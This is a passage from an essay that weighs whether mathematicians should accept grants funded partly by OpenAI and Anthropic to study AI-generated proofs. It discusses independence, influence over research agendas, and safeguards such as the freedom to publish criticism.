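The programme does worse on access. Alonso (2026) explains in *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»* that AGMAI wanted fair access to prevent a hierarchy in world science. If only the foundation's grantees get the models, the programme could add to that hierarchy. A mathematician at a poor university who never wins a grant would fall further behind a colleague at a well-funded institute who also gets free compute.

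The Leiden Declaration called for public funding and public computing to put academics on a more equal footing with companies, according to Scientific American and Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*. Compute from OpenAI and Anthropic gives mathematicians some of the same capacity, but the companies can withdraw it.

The programme meets requests that cost the companies money, but none that would restrict their own research. OpenAI had ruled out one such restriction when it announced AGMAI, saying the group would not be responsible for advising it on the pace of its internal work in mathematics, as Сизов reported. AGMAI still asked the companies to stop the tests, and OpenAI refused.

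No programme could have satisfied everyone on how quickly results should be released. The medallists complained that companies rushed out their results, while AGMAI wanted significant results released "as soon as possible". OpenAI's release of 26 October partly satisfied both, but that is much easier to do with three results than with 372.

### The case for accepting the money

Early news reports quote little from mathematicians about the programme. EconoTimes and Stenlund include no mathematicians' views on whether to accept the money. Hairer, Cohn and others have written about dealing with AI companies in general, and much of what they say applies to the programme.

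Refusing a grant will not remove the proofs that already exist. A computer scientist who works on approximation needs to know how the proof of the unique games conjecture works, even if she thinks OpenAI should never have run the model. If nobody pays her to study it, she will have to use time meant for her own research or wait for somebody else to do it.

András Juhász of Oxford gives a broader reason in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He admits he fears for his own job, but thinks many recent statements confuse such fears with the purpose of research. He sees that purpose as expanding public knowledge and understanding of mathematics, whether people or AI models make the discoveries. He wants to preserve people's ability to explore mathematics, but not to keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working. Someone who agrees with him should welcome funding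 for the work of turning a company's manuscript into shared knowledge.

Mathematicians have also long taken money from business. The Simons Foundation's fortune comes from a hedge fund, and a trading firm helps fund Mathlib. Few people think this has corrupted the theorems. Unlike a hedge fund, though, OpenAI gains if mathematicians praise a particular proof, so it is useful to have the foundation, which has no AI models to promote, between OpenAI and the grantee.

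If mathematicians turned down the foundation's grants, the companies would also make more of the decisions. OpenAI had already chosen its own shepherds by late October, and without the grants, efforts like that would be the main organised way to study the results.

The summit report from Harvard CMSA also favours partnerships with companies. But the participants included people from industry, so their support is weaker evidence than the same advice from academics alone.

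#### Hairer's reasons for talking to the companies

Hairer made the clearest case for dealing with AI companies when he explained why he had joined AGMAI. He was defending unpaid advice, not grants, and gave four reasons:

1. Companies had been releasing famous results with very poor scholarship and little effort at presentation. If mathematicians refuse to say how to do better when a company asks, they can hardly complain afterwards.
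2. AI has already changed mathematical research and raised hard questions about credit and understanding. Ignoring the companies on principle is what an ostrich would do.
3. OpenAI had made an effort, however late and small. Rejecting it outright would give the company an easy publicity win, because it could portray mathematicians as "out of touch luddites".
4. The Fields Medallists' declaration called on the companies to address its complaints urgently. He would have felt like a hypocrite if he had then turned down the first real chance to open a channel to them.

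The first reason applies well to money. AGMAI told the companies to pay for human understanding, so mathematicians who refused all such payments would have little basis for complaining that the companies leave the work to them.

The other reasons apply less well. The second does not require anyone to accept a grant, since a mathematician can talk to OpenAI without taking its money. The third is also a reason to refuse, since a company's publicists can use an acceptance at least as easily as a refusal. As for the fourth, AGMAI is already a free channel to the companies.

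Hairer also cites the lack of pay as evidence that AGMAI is independent. By that standard, a grantee is less independent than he is. But an adviser can speak for mathematicians unpaid because it takes only a few hours a week, while a postdoc who spends a year on one proof needs to be paid.

### The case against

A company that publishes proofs nobody understands avoids the work of explaining them. AGMAI warned that companies which use such releases as marketing ignore "substantial negative externalities", meaning burdens on other people. Paying a postdoc to spend six months on each family of results would use up the whole $15 million, and OpenAI's pledge would cover only a third of that. Either Anthropic and the foundation would pay for the rest of the work on OpenAI's release, or mathematicians would do it unpaid.

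The pledge is also small by OpenAI's standards, since $5 million may be no more than the computing bill for the Navier–Stokes proof.

Henry Cohn of MIT compares AI-generated solutions to technical debt, a programmers' term for the work that a quick fix leaves for later. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) argues that nobody can neatly separate answers from understanding. People outside mathematics who hope to get only an answer often need the explanation to tell which question they should have asked. If he is right, a company that delivers only the answer leaves out much of what makes it useful, and a workshop supplies only a little of what is missing.

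Accepting the money could also make the companies' behaviour look acceptable. Hairer thought it would be very naive to expect the companies not to spin whatever AGMAI said. Within three weeks, AHM complained that OpenAI claimed to derive its legitimacy from the group. Grants would give the companies more to cite, such as a list of respected institutes whose researchers study their proofs with their models. Some of those researchers would later become paying customers.

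The companies might influence which questions people study even if they don't interfere in any grant. OpenAI chose the problems it gave its model, so if grants pay people to read the model's results, OpenAI will help decide what young mathematicians work on for the next few years. A topologist with an original question may find it easier to get paid for reading OpenAI's answer to a different question than for working on her own. The foundation could reduce this risk by inviting proposals that start from a mathematician's own question and use an AI-produced proof only where it helps.

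In a comment on Hairer's post, Jerome Buzzi suggested that AI companies could easily have hired academic mathematicians if they had cared at all about academic standards, and that mathematicians would do better to organise themselves and study what the new tools mean for them. His argument is a good reason to doubt the companies' sincerity but a weaker reason to refuse the programme, which is supposed to pay for discussions of what the tools mean for mathematicians. Mathematicians on a company's payroll would also be less free to criticise it than the foundation's grantees are.

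The complaint about cost is a better reason to ask for more money than to refuse this money, because refusing would leave mathematicians to cover the whole cost instead of part of it. The complaints about legitimacy and influence are harder to answer, because the harm falls on the whole profession while the grantee gets the salary. One postdoc who turns down a grant barely changes how the public sees OpenAI, so most postdocs who are offered one will accept, even if they think the profession as a whole should refuse.

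Whether a collective refusal would work depends on how much the companies need mathematicians. The companies need them less than they did a year ago to confirm that a proof is correct, because models can now write many of the formal proofs, but still need them to judge which results matter and to turn proofs into methods that other people can use. That gives mathematicians some bargaining power, but probably not enough to make OpenAI stop testing its unreleased models. On balance, taking the money and bargaining over its terms makes more sense than refusing it.

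### Which safeguards would matter?

Before signing, a grantee should know who chose the project, whether anyone can stop her from publishing criticism, and whether she has to use the donors' models.

The foundation's control of the awards partly answers the first, but a donor can have influence without a vote. For example, a company employee might suggest topics for a call or comment on a shortlist. The foundation could rule this out by keeping applications confidential from both companies and publishing any advice they give on the calls.

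The reported terms do not guarantee grantees the freedom to publish criticism. This safeguard matters most for the programme's first aim, since an evaluation that a company could delay or soften would be of little use. The foundation can promise not to cancel a critic's grant, but OpenAI and Anthropic control the accounts through which grantees use their models. A mathematician who reports an embarrassing error halfway through a project might lose access to the models even if she kept her salary. The companies would therefore also need to promise in writing not to withdraw access because of what a grantee publishes.

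A grant agreement could copy the rule for AGMAI's members, who can speak freely about anything that is not confidential. It could limit what counts as confidential to, for example, unreleased models and security flaws.

The reported terms include access to the companies' models but don't specify whether grantees must use them. Requiring this would be a mistake. Someone comparing Claude with GPT should be free to conclude that a third company's model is better, and an AHM member who wants to read a proof with pencil and paper should also be able to get a grant. The programme could easily allow for this by letting applicants request only cash.

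The foundation also has some experience, through Empire AI, of providing computing power that does not come from an AI company. A team writing Lean proofs could run an open model at a similar shared centre without sending its unfinished ideas to OpenAI or Anthropic. The best open models are some months behind the companies' own, so the team might work more slowly.

Until the companies promise not to cut off critics' access to their models, a mathematician who wants to examine the companies' proofs should ask for as much of the grant as possible in cash. She could then pay to use any model she liked, and would still have a salary if one of the companies closed her account.
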